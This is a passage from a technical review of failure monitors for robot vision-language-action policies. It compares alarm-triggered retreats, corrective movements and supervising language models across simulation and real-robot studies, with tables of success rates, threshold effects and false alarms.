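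In their method, a probe on the policy's internal activity estimates the risk of failure. When the risk crosses a threshold, the arm retraces its recent path and the policy tries again. *RESETTLE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller response. Its monitor samples two action plans for the same image. If the plans disagree strongly at two planning steps in a row, the robot makes one corrective movement towards a similar moment in a successful demonstration, and then the policy resumes control.

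In *Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model checks the robot's progress. If the task stalls, the model first rewords the instruction. After repeated failures, it can briefly take control of the arm.

| Study | Policy and tests | Success alone | Success with alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landeg and Tambe | SmolVLA, LIBERO-Long | 61.0% | 68.4% |
| Landeg and Tambe | π0-FAST, LIBERO-Long | 85.3% | 92.4% |
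| Landeg and Tambe | π0.5, LIBERO-Long | 94.7% | 96.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | FastWAM, LIBERO-Plus | 49.3% | 58.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 70.0% | 73.7% |
| Shen and colleagues | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, RoboCasa365 | 57.5% | 70.5% |

These gains are consistent with the results for resets, because a retreat or a small correction takes far less time than starting again, and these studies count completed tasks rather than time. CheckVLA, the world-model monitor from Liu and colleagues, also raised the success rate under artificial disturbances from 28.6% to 47.6%, with a reported harm rate of 2.8%.

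#### Choosing the threshold for the response

The best alarm threshold depends on how long the response lasts. With π0.5, Landeg and Tambe found that at a risk threshold of 0.90, retreats of 50 steps raised success by 0.8 points, while retreats of up to 150 steps lowered it by 1.9 points. Long retreats use up the time limit, so frequent alarms may leave too little time to finish. At a threshold of 0.99, the short retreats raised success by 1.6 points and the long ones no longer clearly lowered it.

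The kind of shift matters too. The next table shows Chen and colleagues' results for another policy, QwenPI, on LIBERO-Plus.

| Shift | Success alone | Success with corrections | Runs with a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.7% | 59.9% | 44.3% |
| Lighting | 98.0% | 97.8% | 2.7% |
| Background | 97.6% | 98.6% | 10.8% |
| Sensor noise | 86.2% | 86.9% | 8.0% |
| Object layout | 79.1% | 80.1% | 26.2% |
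| Robot start | 61.0% | 82.4% | 85.2% |
| Instruction | 94.5% | 94.7% | 2.3% |

Most of the overall gain comes from runs in which the arm started in an unusual position, where moving it towards a familiar one is an obvious remedy. Among the changes to what the policy sees, the gain exceeded about one point only with the camera shift.

Lowering the threshold from the 95th to the 85th percentile of disagreement on training data raised success from 82.4% to 84.2% when the robot started in unusual positions. Under sensor noise, the same change reduced success from 86.9% to 79.5%, which was worse than the policy did without any help.

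It is unclear how many false alarms accompanied these corrections. In a separate analysis with the same threshold rule, Chen and colleagues report alarms in 9% to 43% of successful runs, with the highest rate under sensor noise. But the table shows corrections in only 8% of all noise runs, so the two sets of figures are inconsistent.

#### Rescues that would have happened anyway

A policy may succeed on a second attempt by chance, so a count of rescued runs can overstate how much the alarms helped. Shen and colleagues checked this with a control that repeated the original instruction every 160 steps and used no second model. The table covers the same 200 simulated kitchen scenes. The policy alone completed 115 of them.

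| Version | Failures rescued | Successes lost | Total successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated instruction | 17 of 85 | 19 of 115 | 113 |
| Supervising model (GPT-6 Astra) | 37 of 85 | 11 of 115 | 141 |

The control also rescued 15 of the 37 rescued scenes and failed in all 11 lost ones. Without it, all the rescues and losses would seem to be due to the model. The net gain of 26 scenes is still far larger than chance would explain.

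Recovery was a bigger problem than detection. The model intervened in 46 of the 48 scenes that neither the policy alone nor the supervised version completed. The robot completed 20 of 65 scenes when the model took control of the arm and 19 of 31 when the model only reworded the instruction, although the model generally took control in harder cases. Shen and colleagues cite work by Soddy and colleagues, who predicted failures of another VLA early but found that none of four responses reliably helped. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports a similar gap between predicting and preventing failures in language-model agents that don't control robots, with interventions doing the most harm where the agent usually succeeded on its own.

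The supervision is also slow. It needed an average of 71 model requests per run, and waiting for the answers took 87% of the elapsed time. Unlike a simulation, a real robot can't pause the scene to wait for an answer while an object is slipping.

#### Results on real robots

Chen and colleagues ran three short tasks on a real arm, with 20 attempts per task for each policy, both with and without corrections. With corrections, successes rose from 46 to 53 of 60 for QwenPI and from 53 to 57 of 60 for a second policy. Either gain alone could be due to chance, although both policies did better with corrections. Podolinsky and colleagues also report higher success on a real robot when VLA-TuG's alarms triggered steering of the policy.

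In *RoboMonitor* (2026), alarms trigger predefined recovery routines. During 40 attempts at a real packing task, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13. It completed 35 of the 40 attempts, with no false alarms. The robot might have completed some of those 13 attempts without help, so the count doesn't measure how much the alarms helped. Even 40 failure-free attempts without a false alarm would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%, and this test had fewer failure-free attempts than that.

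False alarms matter least when the robot is still training in simulation, because they waste some computation but can't damage a robot or interrupt a person. Huang and colleagues used ActProbe while further training a policy by trial and error, and matched the usual result with 2.9 times fewer simulated interactions.
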